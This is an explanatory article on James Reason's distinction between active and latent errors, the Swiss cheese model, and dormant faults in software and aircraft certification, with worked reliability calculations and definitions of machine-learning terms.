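# Active and Latent Errors in the Design of Automated and AI Systems

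## The accidents and ideas behind the distinction

Active and latent errors are two kinds of human error that contribute to accidents. An active error causes harm almost immediately, and is usually made by someone operating the system or working directly with it, such as a pilot, nurse or train driver. A latent error is a mistaken decision by someone further away, such as a designer or manager, that creates a weakness which may go unnoticed for years until another event exposes it. The British psychologist James Reason drew this distinction in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), after a series of industrial and transport disasters in the 1980s. Aviation and medicine later adopted his terms. They also fit software and AI systems, whose designers make many important decisions long before anyone uses the product.

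Reason was writing about sociotechnical systems, in which people, organisations and machines work together and can fail together. In an airline, for example, every flight depends on the aircraft, but also on crews, mechanics, controllers, the office that draws up the rosters and the regulator that licenses them all. A roster that leaves a mechanic too tired to work carefully affects the flight's safety as much as the bolt he tightens.

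People in dangerous industries add defences, which are barriers, checks, alarms or procedures meant to stop an error from causing harm. Reason mentions physical barriers, automatic shutdown and spare equipment, some of it deliberately of a different design from the equipment it backs up. An example of a procedure is having a second nurse read the label before an injection. Reason judged that by 1990 such measures had largely protected many high-risk technologies against any single failure. A disaster then needed several failures together, and investigators found that many of these had existed before the emergency began.

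### The ferry at Zeebrugge

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. It was a roll-on/roll-off ship, so cars and lorries drove in through large doors near the waterline, onto a deck that ran the length of the hull without dividing walls. As the ship gathered speed, water came in through the doorway and spread across the deck, and the ferry capsized within minutes. The official summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193, five more than the 188 deaths confirmed in the formal investigation's report of September 1987.

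The assistant bosun, a junior member of the deck crew, was responsible for closing the doors, but he was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was supposed to make sure that someone had closed them, but he left the car deck before anyone had. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no instrument to show their position. He followed the usual practice of assuming that the ship was ready for sea unless an officer reported a problem.

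Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who led the formal investigation, blamed these three men and suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer. He also found fault at every level of management, up to the board of directors, and wrote of a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. Captains in the fleet had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had refused.

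Reason added that the crew that evening was overworked and short-staffed, and that management was pressing hard for the ship to keep to a tight schedule for docking at Dover. He also noted that an unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had left the ferry nose-down, with the open doorway closer to the water. Nobody on the car deck had chosen the staffing, the timetable or the berth, or had decided that the bridge did not need a warning light.

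Accident investigators had usually concentrated on whoever stood closest to the controls. Reason identified two exceptions, Sheen's inquiry and Desmond Fennell's investigation of a fire at King's Cross underground station in London. He read both as treating the people at the front line as "inheritors of system defects" which others had created through poor design, conflicting goals and bad management. That is a slightly generous summary of Sheen, who was severe on the ship's officers. Still, Sheen's findings made it hard to blame only the assistant bosun who had been asleep. If he had woken up, the ferry would very probably have reached Dover, but the company would have gone on sending out ships that could flood because one man was asleep.

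Besides Zeebrugge, Reason drew mainly on the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl reactor explosion, both in 1986, and the 1987 King's Cross fire.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Before he turned to organisations, Reason spent years studying the errors of individuals. In *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, Rick Darby (2014) retells how that work began. One afternoon in the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when his cat started howling for food. He opened a tin and spooned cat food into the teapot. Both routines were so familiar that he could do either with his mind elsewhere, and the howling led him to mix a step from feeding the cat into making tea.

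Reason came to define an error as a planned sequence of actions that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. A pedestrian killed by falling space debris has made no error, while a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has still played a bad shot. When there is an error, Reason asks whether the plan or its execution failed.

In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, as with the cat food. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as going upstairs to fetch a pair of glasses and coming down without them. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan correctly but the plan itself is wrong, as when a driver takes the road he is sure is quickest and arrives an hour late. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. For example, a driver who wants to get home, and has no wish to hurt anyone, drives at 50 where he knows the limit is 40.

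Reason used a scheme by the Danish control engineer Jens Rasmussen to divide mistakes further into two kinds. In one, a person applies a ready-made solution, such as a checklist, to a problem it does not fit. In the other, no ready-made solution exists, and the person works one out incorrectly.

Distinguishing slips from mistakes helps people catch errors in time. A slip is often easy to notice because the result is plainly not what the person meant to do. Darby reports that mistakes are much harder to detect because everything goes according to plan, sometimes for a long time, and that even after a mistake is discovered, people may disagree about whether it was one. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995), a paper on health care, adds that different types of error occur in different parts of an organisation and require different methods of managing the risk. Designers and executives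 spend their days planning and judging, so their errors are presumably mostly mistakes.

Reason added violations to the scheme because of Chernobyl. In Darby's retelling, he traced the explosion to two unsafe acts. Early in a test of the voltage generator, an unintended slip left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators could not raise it to the level they wanted and knowingly continued, in serious breach of the safety rules. They did not fully understand the physics of the reactor, and they were determined to finish the test, which concerned a device for keeping the plant safe if it lost power. Psychologists can explain the slip by attention and habit, but to explain the decision to continue, they also need to consider the rules, the operators' motives and the institution around them. At this point Reason's work widened from individual minds to organisations.

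Reason preferred to reduce violations by making the rules worth following, with procedures that are correct, available and the quickest way to do the job. He did not think tougher punishment would do much, because the benefit of breaking a rule is immediate, most people get away with it, and the accident it might cause is remote from their experience. Some workers cannot meet their targets without breaking rules.

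### Earlier thinkers

Researchers were suspicious of the phrase "human error" before Reason wrote about it. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe how investigators in the 1940s blamed military air crashes on pilot error because other pilots flew the same aircraft safely. Fitts and Jones then studied what pilots did in the cockpit. They found that pilots quite often misread instruments or worked the wrong control, especially under heavy demands. They could link these errors to particular features of the displays and layout, so the useful response was to redesign the cockpit. Woods and Cook also use two terms common in this literature. The "sharp end" is where pilots or nurses deal directly with the process, and the "blunt end" is where administrators, regulators and suppliers shape the conditions of that work.

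Barry Turner, a British sociologist, came closest to Reason's idea. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he described an incubation period, often years long, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood until an incident exposes them. The retrospective article *Barry Turner* reports that Reason later credited Turner with laying the groundwork for understanding how organisations break down.

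Jens Rasmussen and his colleague O. M. Pedersen worked on risk analysis for nuclear plants, in which engineers estimate the probability of each chain of failures that could end in an accident. In *Formalized Search Strategies for Human Risk Contributions* (1982), they proposed to keep using the results and assumptions of such an analysis as a reference for controlling risk, with operating experience as feedback. Suppose the analysts assume that staff test a backup pump every month. If the tests lapse, the calculated risk no longer applies to the plant, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Reason cites their later paper, *Human Factors in Probabilistic Risk Analysis and in Risk Management* (1984), beside his own definitions.

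The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He held that most accidents stem from one major, preventable failure, but that a substantial minority come from small failures that interact in unexpected ways. If a system is also tightly coupled, so that one step follows another too fast for operators to intervene, he thought some such accidents were inevitable, however good the safety devices. Reason adopted Perrow's concepts of complexity and coupling but not his fatalism, because he believed that people with enough access to a system and knowledge of it could find many of its weaknesses in advance.

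### Some terms from machine learning

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules that the computer follows. In machine learning, developers have the computer work out a procedure from examples or from trial and error. The result is a model, which is a mathematical function that often has billions of adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and computes an output, such as a label or a reply. Training sets the adjustable numbers. A program compares the model's outputs with the ones the developers want, adjusts the numbers slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this a huge number of times. Engineers don't pick the individual numbers, and reading them seldom explains why the model gave a particular answer.

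Training data are the examples a model learns from. A system that sorts X-rays might learn from images that radiologists have labelled. A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word, mostly from very large amounts of text. Developers choose the data, and their choices affect the model's behaviour long after training ends.

Many tasks have no ready set of correct answers, but a person or a program can score attempts at them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a training environment, which is a task with automatic scoring. In one such environment, the model might have to repair faulty software, with a reward of 1 if the repaired version passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The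 developers want working software, but the training process uses only the test results.

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions itself, through tools such as a browser or a code environment, whereas a chatbot replies and leaves a person to decide what to do with the reply. The agent runs in a loop. The model reads the task and the current state and issues a command, the surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. A run can take a handful of steps or thousands. Whoever sets up the agent also decides which tools it has, which files and accounts it can reach, and when it must wait for a person's approval.

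An evaluation tests a finished or nearly finished model or agent. The system's developers or outside assessors give it a set of tasks and score the results, usually before release and sometimes again afterwards. The tasks may look just like those used in training, but training uses a reward to change the model, whereas people use evaluation scores to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or send it back for more work.

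## What makes a failure active or latent

Reason published his definitions in a 1990 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions B* (vol. 327, pp. 475–484). Active failures are "those errors and violations having an immediate adverse effect". Latent failures are decisions or actions whose harmful effects may lie dormant until they combine with a trigger, a local event or operating state that helps them get past the system's defences. The trigger can be an active failure, but it can also be a technical fault or an unusual condition that involves no error, such as Reason's example of the very cold night before the Challenger launch.

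He added a sentence to each definition about who tends to cause the failure. Active failures generally come from people at the front line, while latent failures most often come from people "removed in both time and space" from the controls. He included regulators and maintenance staff in this second group, as well as designers and managers. The definitions therefore classify a failure both by when the harm appears and by how far the person was from the operation.

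Reason gave more weight to timing than to distance. He wrote that the "defining feature" of latent failures was that they existed "well before the onset of a recognizable accident sequence". He described distance only as a tendency, using the words "generally" and "most likely". He used the same hedges in *Latent errors and systems disasters*, a chapter of his book *Human Error* from the same year, where he also listed construction workers among the people upstream.

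The two criteria usually agree. A train driver acts on the moving train, so if he passes a red signal he may be in danger within seconds. The engineer who planned the signals can affect that train only through things that last, such as equipment and rules, and a flaw in those can exist for years before it affects a train.

Because timing and distance agree so often, some writers sort failures by distance alone, and Reason came close to doing so himself. In *Human error*, a short article for doctors with the same main title as his book, Reason (2000) described active failures as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. He then added that such acts have a direct and usually short-lived effect on the defences. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, who also write about health care, place active failures at the level of unsafe acts and latent failures higher up in the system.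 Sorting by distance is easier for investigators, because an organisation chart shows each person's position, while people often disagree about when an accident began. But it misleads them whenever someone close to the equipment leaves a weakness that could cause harm later, or someone far from it causes harm at once.

### Four cases

Suppose a technician services the standby pump at a chemical plant and forgets to reopen a valve. Seven months later the main pump fails, the standby starts, and no water comes through. Judged by timing, the technician left a latent failure. He was removed from the accident in time, but it is odd to call him removed in space, because he worked on the pump itself.

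Reason nevertheless counted maintenance staff among the upstream sources. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) likewise uses missing O-rings (rubber seals) on an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 airliner as its example of latent failures. The 2000 article lists designers, builders, procedure writers and top managers but not maintenance staff, so read literally, it would make the technician's lapse active. Timing is a more useful test here, and it makes the lapse latent. The plant had no working backup for seven months, and anyone who tested the standby pump in that time would have found out.

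Suppose a pilot mistypes one digit of the route before departure, so the flight computer holds the wrong longitude for a point over the ocean. The aircraft flies normally for five hours and then turns towards the wrong place. By distance, this is an active failure, because the pilot was at the controls. By timing, the answer depends on when the accident sequence began. An investigator could start the sequence with the typing error itself, or with the wrong turn five hours later. Reason gave no rule for choosing the start and did not say how long "well before" is, so five hours could count as long compared with the flight or short compared with the life of the airline.

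The later start fits his word "recognizable" better, because the flight looked normal until the turn. On that reading, the pilot, a front-line operator, created a latent condition. Many investigators would probably still call the error active, and they would have a point, because the wrong digit disappears when the crew enters the next route. The same wrong digit in the navigation data that the airline loads into all its aircraft would affect every crew on that route until someone corrected it. Whether the pilot's error is called active or latent, the delay gave the other pilot five hours to check the route.

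At a payments company, an engineer changes a setting on the live servers, and within seconds shops across the country cannot take cards. The failure is active because the harm is immediate, although her distance from operations as a system designer might suggest a latent one. This conflict mostly disappears if distance depends on what she was doing at the time, whatever her job title. While changing a running service, she was as close to it as a signalman is to his lever. This does not resolve the technician's case, though, because he was just as close to his pump. The outage may also have had an earlier cause, if someone had arranged the servers so that one change reached all of them at once.

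In the hardest of these cases, the designer makes no error. An engineer designs the sprinklers for a warehouse that will hold tinned food, and they are ample for it. Twelve years later the owner lets the building to a firm that stores foam mattresses, which burn much more fiercely, and nobody rechecks the sprinklers. The weakness began on the day the mattresses arrived, so if there is a fire, its cause is not an engineer's error that lay dormant for twelve years. Anyone who checked the original calculations would find no fault in them.

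The owner's decision to let the building without a check may well have been a latent error, but the same weakness could arise without one. Suppose the food company stays, and its suppliers gradually change from tins to plastic tubs. Over several years the contents of the warehouse become more flammable, yet no one could fairly call any single decision a mistake.

### From latent errors to latent conditions

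Reason used the term "latent failures" in his 1990 paper and "latent errors" in his book of the same year. Both terms suggest that someone had made a mistake earlier. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he replaced them with "latent conditions". *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of Reason's accident models, traces the new term to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with Reason for many years. Wreathall explained in a 2014 interview that a decision could create latent conditions without being an error itself. By 2000 Reason was writing that the decisions of designers and senior managers "may be mistaken, but they need not be".

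A hospital with one pharmacist on duty at night may assign her to the emergency department. A nurse on another ward then has nobody to check an unusual dose. The managers may have had good reasons and no better option, but the ward still has a weakness long before any patient is harmed.

In 1990, Reason already accepted that fallible decisions were inevitable in design and management, and he thought it more important to detect and recover from their consequences than to try to prevent the decisions themselves. But he meant decisions that later prove to be mistaken. The newer wording also covers decisions that remain defensible after the accident, like the pharmacist's posting or the original sprinklers. A review meant to find problems in advance will miss both if it looks only for bad decisions.

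The new term also separates an error, which is something a person does, from a condition, which is the state of things afterwards. The technician's lapse lasted a moment, but the closed valve lay dormant for seven months. When an investigator describes the two separately, it matters less whether the technician counts as front-line or upstream, because anyone's lapse can leave a valve shut.

Reason described two kinds of adverse effect that latent conditions can have. They can provoke errors in the workplace through time pressure, understaffing, fatigue, inexperience or poor equipment. They can also leave lasting weaknesses in the defences, such as alarms that staff have learned not to trust or procedures that nobody can follow. The same condition can do both. If the ward's pharmacist is on another floor, a hurried nurse is more likely to get the dose wrong, and the pharmacist is not there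 to notice the error.

The change of wording also affects blame. Woods and colleagues open their book with a parable about a man who must type one number when a screen shows A and another when it shows B. One day he types the number for A when the screen shows B, and the machine blows up. Most people blame the man, but some "enlightened people" blame the managers and designers. The designers say they followed the rules of their profession, others say they could not have known the consequences, and someone mentions deadlines and budgets. When someone in the crowd points out that the critics have the benefit of hindsight, the enlightened people do not know how to reply.

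In the parable, the enlightened people have stopped accusing the operator of error and accuse the designers instead, and the designers defend themselves much as the operator might have. An investigator who speaks of latent conditions can accept that the designers acted reasonably and still insist that they change the machine.

However, the milder term "condition" can let people off too easily. The managers who refused to give the Herald of Free Enterprise a warning light for its bow doors made a mistake, and "latent error" is a better name for decisions like theirs. A condition is also harder to delimit than an error, because almost anything in place before an accident, from the staff canteen's opening hours to the width of a corridor, could qualify if an investigator can connect it with the outcome. The term is useful only if the investigator says what the condition made more likely or which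 defence it weakened.

### Resident pathogens

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", which a body can carry without falling ill until they combine with stress or a poison. An accident in a well-defended system, like heart disease, has no single cause. In his view, each contributing factor is necessary but none is sufficient alone.

Reason drew several general assumptions from this comparison. The more pathogens a system contains, the more likely it is that some of them will coincide with the triggers needed to complete an accident. Complex, tightly coupled and opaque systems contain more pathogens, although fewer may be enough to cause an accident in a simpler system because it has fewer defences. People higher in an organisation have more opportunity to create pathogens. Foreseeing all the local triggers is virtually impossible, but people with enough access and knowledge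 can assess the pathogens beforehand. Reason's conclusion about where safety effort is most effective rests mainly on this last assumption.

The comparison with pathogens is a little misleading. Counting latent conditions is of little use for predicting accidents unless someone also judges how serious each one is and which others it could combine with. Otherwise, a blocked fire exit and a misprinted telephone list count equally. Many latent conditions are also side effects of useful arrangements, so removing one, unlike curing an infection, can create a problem elsewhere. If the hospital moves its night pharmacist to the ward, the emergency department has nobody to check its doses.

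Reason saw a more basic difficulty, writing in the 1990 paper that the metaphor was far from being a workable theory and that its terms were "still unacceptably vague". He compared it with accident proneness, an older theory that some people are by nature more likely to have accidents. Researchers had found that the people who had more than their share of accidents in one period were mostly not the same people as in the next. Attempts to describe an accident-prone personality had also largely failed.

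The pathogen idea would also fail, Reason thought, if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect, for one particular accident in one particular system. An investigator can find some existing weakness after almost any accident, but the plant next door may have just as many that nobody has looked for because it has had no accident. Reason therefore asked for general indicators of a system's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white-cell count, and for proof that they were related to accidents across many kinds of system. He did not claim in 1990 that the idea had passed this demanding test.

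### From a paper napkin to Swiss cheese

The best-known picture of Reason's theory began on a paper napkin in a pub. Larouzee and Le Coze write that Wreathall was staying with Reason one evening in 1987, while Reason was struggling with *Human Error*. Reason felt that to understand what went wrong, they should first be able to say what ought to go right. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, and Reason added the holes. The planes reflected Wreathall's training in nuclear engineering, where designers practise "defence in depth" by placing several safeguards one behind another, so that if one fails the next may still hold.

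Reason's 1990 version has five planes in a row. The first represents senior decision makers, who set goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time, and the second represents line managers, who run departments such as training and maintenance. Next come the preconditions for good work, such as reliable equipment and alert staff, then the work itself, and finally the defences. A problem can pass through all five. For example, executives cut a budget, the scheduling office assigns fewer people to each shift, the staff become tired and rushed, and one of them skips a step. The same round of cuts also removed the check that would have caught the omission.

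Tracing a problem back to its source is much harder. Reason noted that poor training can produce a heavy workload, time pressure or ignorance of the system, and that time pressure can also come from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or maintenance failures. An investigator who finds a rushed worker therefore does not yet know which of these was the cause. Reason assumed that senior executives' decisions were the main source of weaknesses, but he added that people at every level bring their own ignorance, stress and lack of motivation to work.

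Reason kept redrawing his diagram of accidents during the 1990s. He learned from accident reports, including those on Challenger, that a catastrophe could happen without any active error. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he therefore added a separate path to a 1993 version, running directly from management decisions to the defences. A 1995 version ran from top to bottom, with one path for human errors and another for failures of the barriers. In 1997 he reduced the diagram to hazards, defences and losses, with a triangle beneath them for the unsafe acts, workplace factors and organisational factors that could weaken the defences.

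Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation in the early 1990s, came up with the Swiss cheese comparison because the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings reminded him of it. A 1995 book on aviation made some use of the comparison. Reason adopted it fully in his 2000 article because he was writing for doctors, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power.

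Reason's 2000 diagram shows several slices between a hazard and the losses it could cause. Each slice is a layer of defence with holes in it, and an arrow passes through holes that happen to line up. In a hospital, the slices might be the pharmacist's check of a prescription, the nurse's check of the label and a scanner that matches the drug to the patient's wristband. On most nights, one of these catches a wrong dose. The patient is harmed when the pharmacist is elsewhere, someone interrupts the nurse and the scanner is broken, all on the same night.

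The meaning of the slices changed between 1990 and 2000. In 1990, only the last of the five planes represented defences, and the others represented parts of the organisation. In the 2000 version, all the slices are defences, and senior managers no longer have their own slice. Their decisions are mentioned only in the text, as a cause of some of the holes. The simpler picture is easier to remember, but it leaves out the path from senior managers to front-line staff that Reason had tried to show in 1990.

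The diagram also doesn't distinguish active failures from latent conditions, as Larouzee and Le Coze point out, although Reason explained in the article that holes arise from both. A nurse's momentary distraction and a scanner that has been broken since March look the same. Reason also wrote that the holes continually open, close and move, which is hard to show in a still drawing. Anyone applying the diagram to a real workplace must work out what the layers are, how large the holes are and how long they have been open. Nor does the diagram show whether a hole in one layer makes a hole in the next more likely.

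These omissions matter because so many people rely on the picture. *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004) describes it as the popular template for investigating human factors in transport accidents. In 2005 Thomas Perneger tested how health professionals understood it. As Larouzee and Le Coze recount, he showed them the diagram without explanatory text and asked multiple-choice questions about its parts. He included only people who said they were comfortable with the model.

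Most respondents knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. Only half understood that the arrow led towards an accident; the other half thought it led to an error. Only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding another barrier. Perneger was testing the drawing, not the theory behind it, and his respondents might have done better if they could have consulted Reason's article. Even so, people who felt comfortable with the drawing disagreed about what its main parts meant.

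In a 2006 report that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, Reason and his co-authors said that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, and that nobody had intended it as a scientific model that could be tested that way. People from different professions can use it to discuss an accident together. But two investigators can draw different slices for the same accident, and they need evidence from outside the model to decide between them.

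## Dormant faults in hardware and software

Engineers can sometimes measure the weaknesses that Reason drew as holes in a system's defences. They can count how often a type of alarm breaks, work out how long it usually stays broken, and trace a crash to a particular line of code. They also use "latent" and "active" differently from Reason, so "latent error" can refer to a manager's decision in one book and a wrong number in a computer's memory in another.

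### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines "fault", "error" and "failure" separately, though the words mean nearly the same in everyday speech. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model as highly influential among researchers of dependable systems.

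Suppose a hospital laboratory has a program that calculates when donated blood expires, 35 days after donation, but the programmer forgot about leap years. This defect in the code is a fault, and it stays dormant until a 35-day period includes 29 February. The fault then becomes active, and the program stores an expiry date one day too late. That wrong date is an error, which here means an incorrect state inside the system. The failure occurs when the program prints the date on a label, because the laboratory is then giving its users incorrect information.

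Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents this chain as a repeating sequence in which the failure of one system causes a fault in another. For the ward, the wrong label is a fault in its stock of blood, and it does no harm until a nurse reaches for that bag on the 36th day.

People can break the chain at several points. Developers can work carefully enough to leave no fault in the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call fault avoidance in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Fault tolerance means catching an error before it becomes a failure. The laboratory could have a second program recalculate each date and stop the printer if the dates differ. Engineers can also try to make failures safe, as when a faulty train stops.

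Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent as long as nothing has detected it. The wrong date in the laboratory's database is a latent error until a person or a program detects it. Reason would have used the term for the programmer's oversight that created the fault. A programmer and a psychologist could therefore agree that the laboratory had a latent error but mean events that happened years apart.

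A dormant fault resembles what Reason later called a latent condition, since both can exist for years without doing harm. But the term is narrower, because it covers only hardware and software. A ward with no pharmacist at night has a latent condition even if every machine in the building is free of faults.

Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the laboratory's written requirements had defined every year as 365 days long, the program would match its specification, but the labels would still be wrong.

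### Parts that break without anyone noticing

Aircraft engineers have their own meaning for "latent failure". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs, and its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a latent failure as one "that is not detected or annunciated when it occurs". An example is a cargo-hold smoke detector that has stopped working without setting off a warning in the cockpit.

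An earlier draft defined a latent failure as one that was not apparent to the flight crew or maintenance staff. Brazil's aviation authority objected that mechanics do find such failures at scheduled inspections, and the FAA agreed and changed the wording. A latent failure in this sense is usually temporary, and engineers want to know how long it lasts.

The FAA also distinguishes failures from errors. A mechanic who fits a part backwards makes an error, which may cause a failure but is not one itself. The agency does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crews or maintenance staff. Its calculations therefore exclude most of what Reason wrote about, although in its guidance it tells manufacturers to allow for such mistakes in other ways.

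| Phrase | In Reason's work | In computing | In aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent error | A mistaken decision or action, usually upstream, whose harm comes later | A wrong state inside the system that nothing has detected | Not a standard term |
| Latent failure | His 1990 name for the same thing | Not a standard term | A part that has failed without any warning |
| Active | Describes an error or violation that does harm at once | Describes a fault that is now producing errors | Describes a failure that shows itself when it happens |

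The aviation meaning has the advantage that engineers can calculate with it. If the sensor in a boiler house's gas alarm burns out, the alarm stays silent, just as it does on a normal day. Suppose alarms of this type fail at random at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests this one every τ hours and repairs it immediately if it has failed.

If λτ is small, the chance that the alarm has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero, just after one test, to λτ just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

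unavailability ≈ λτ/2

The same result follows from how long a broken alarm goes undetected. The alarm is about as likely to fail early in the interval between checks as late, so on average it has been broken for half an interval when the technician finds it.

Let λ be 0.00001 per hour, which is one failure in about 11 years of continuous service, and let τ be 1,000 hours, or roughly six weeks. Then λτ is 0.01, and the alarm is dead for about 0.005 of the time, or half of one per cent. (The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λτ, gives 0.00498.)

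An accident happens if gas leaks while the alarm is dead. If there is one leak in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. The general formula is

accident rate ≈ d × λτ/2

where d is the demand rate, meaning how often something happens that the alarm ought to catch.

Suppose the owner replaces some old pipes and halves the number of leaks. The accident rate falls to 0.05 × 0.005, or one in 4,000 years. If he instead leaves the pipes alone and has the alarm tested every 500 hours, the rate is 0.1 × 0.0025, which is also one in 4,000 years. Doing both gives one in 8,000. In Reason's terms, the new pipes reduce the number of triggers and the extra tests shorten the time a latent condition lasts. Because the formula multiplies the two, halving either has the same effect, and the owner can choose whichever is cheaper.

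If nobody tests the alarm during a working life of 20 years, λτ is no longer small and the exact formula applies. The alarm is then dead on average for about 53 per cent of that time, and the accident rate is about one in 19 years. Testing the alarm every six weeks cuts that rate to roughly a hundredth. This supports Rasmussen and Pedersen's proposal to keep checking a plant against the assumptions of its risk analysis.

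The formula holds only if every test is perfect. Testing or servicing can itself disable equipment, as when the technician in the earlier example serviced a standby pump and left its valve shut. If one test in 200 leaves the gas alarm switched off until the next test, that adds another 0.005 to its unavailability, as much as all the random breakdowns together. Testing twice as often would then cut the total by only a quarter, from 0.010 to 0.0075.

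A test must also check the part that might have failed. Pressing the button on the alarm may show that the siren works without showing whether the sensor can still detect gas. A dead sensor could then go unnoticed for years, even if the alarm passed every test. The calculation also assumes that leaks and breakdowns are unrelated, which would be wrong if the same frost could crack a pipe and ruin the sensor.

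### The limits for airliners

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, sets limits on latent failures in new airliner designs. The FAA admitted that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with one other failure to cause a catastrophe. European regulators had adopted similar criteria in January 2020.

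Under the general target in section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". The guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may cause such a catastrophe, however unlikely it is.

The rule also covers significant latent failures, meaning those that could combine with other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic result. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures as far as practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can remain hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would still meet its safety targets with the latent failure already present.

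Under the guidance, designers should first look for a reliable monitor that reveals the failure when it happens. If that is impractical, they should have the crew or the equipment carry out frequent checks, for example when the system powers up or before the first flight of the day. The FAA prefers such checks to maintenance visits at long intervals. One acceptable way for a manufacturer to show it has done enough is to keep λ multiplied by the exposure time, the longest period between checks, to no more than 1/1000. The gas alarm, at 0.01, is at ten times this limit, so its owner would have to test it every 100 hours to comply.

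The rule is stricter when only two failures stand between the aircraft and a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

- It would be impractical to add further fault tolerance, such as another backup.
- With one latent failure already present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is "remote", or about one in 100,000 per flight hour at most.
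- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any given active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The second condition protects passengers on flights where the risk is far above average. Suppose a hidden failure is present on one flight in a million, and the second failure happens once in 1,000 flight hours. Multiplying the two gives one catastrophe in a billion hours, which meets the general target. But anyone aboard an aircraft that already has the hidden failure faces a risk of one in 1,000 every hour, so the rule forbids this design.

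Meeting the second and third conditions is not enough either. A latent probability of 1 in 1,000 multiplied by an active failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour gives 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times the general target. At least one of the two has to be well below its limit.

The FAA first proposed applying the 1/1000 limit to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not eliminate, unless meeting it was impractical. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that could do harm only when combined with three or four others. The agency moved the general limit into its guidance and kept the mandatory limit for cases where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe.

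### Faults that are there from the first day

All these calculations concern parts that worked and then broke. A design fault, by contrast, is present in the first unit and every copy. Replacing a worn sensor fixes the problem until the new one wears out, but reinstalling the laboratory's program every week would only bring back the leap-year fault. An inspector who compared the program with the approved version would not find the fault, because both contain it.

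The rate λ has no obvious meaning for such a fault. The faulty program fails every time it receives the same input in the same state, so any randomness comes from the inputs people give it. Shortening τ helps only if the additional tests use inputs that nobody has tried before. Sun and colleagues report that most faults considered in their branch of safety analysis arise during operation, although Avižienis and colleagues' scheme also includes faults that arise during development.

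The FAA accepts that a complex system can have too many possible states to test, and it does not ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of design errors. Manufacturers instead rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. These checks should be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

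Testing can still say something about how often a design will fail, if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

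Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. The 0.3 per cent figure is an upper bound, so the true rate may be zero, but the tests alone can't show that it is.

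Testing alone therefore can't demonstrate very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers typically need to show fewer than one failure in a billion demands for the most critical systems. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one trial per second. If the software were corrected along the way, the earlier trials might no longer count. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must back testing with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong.

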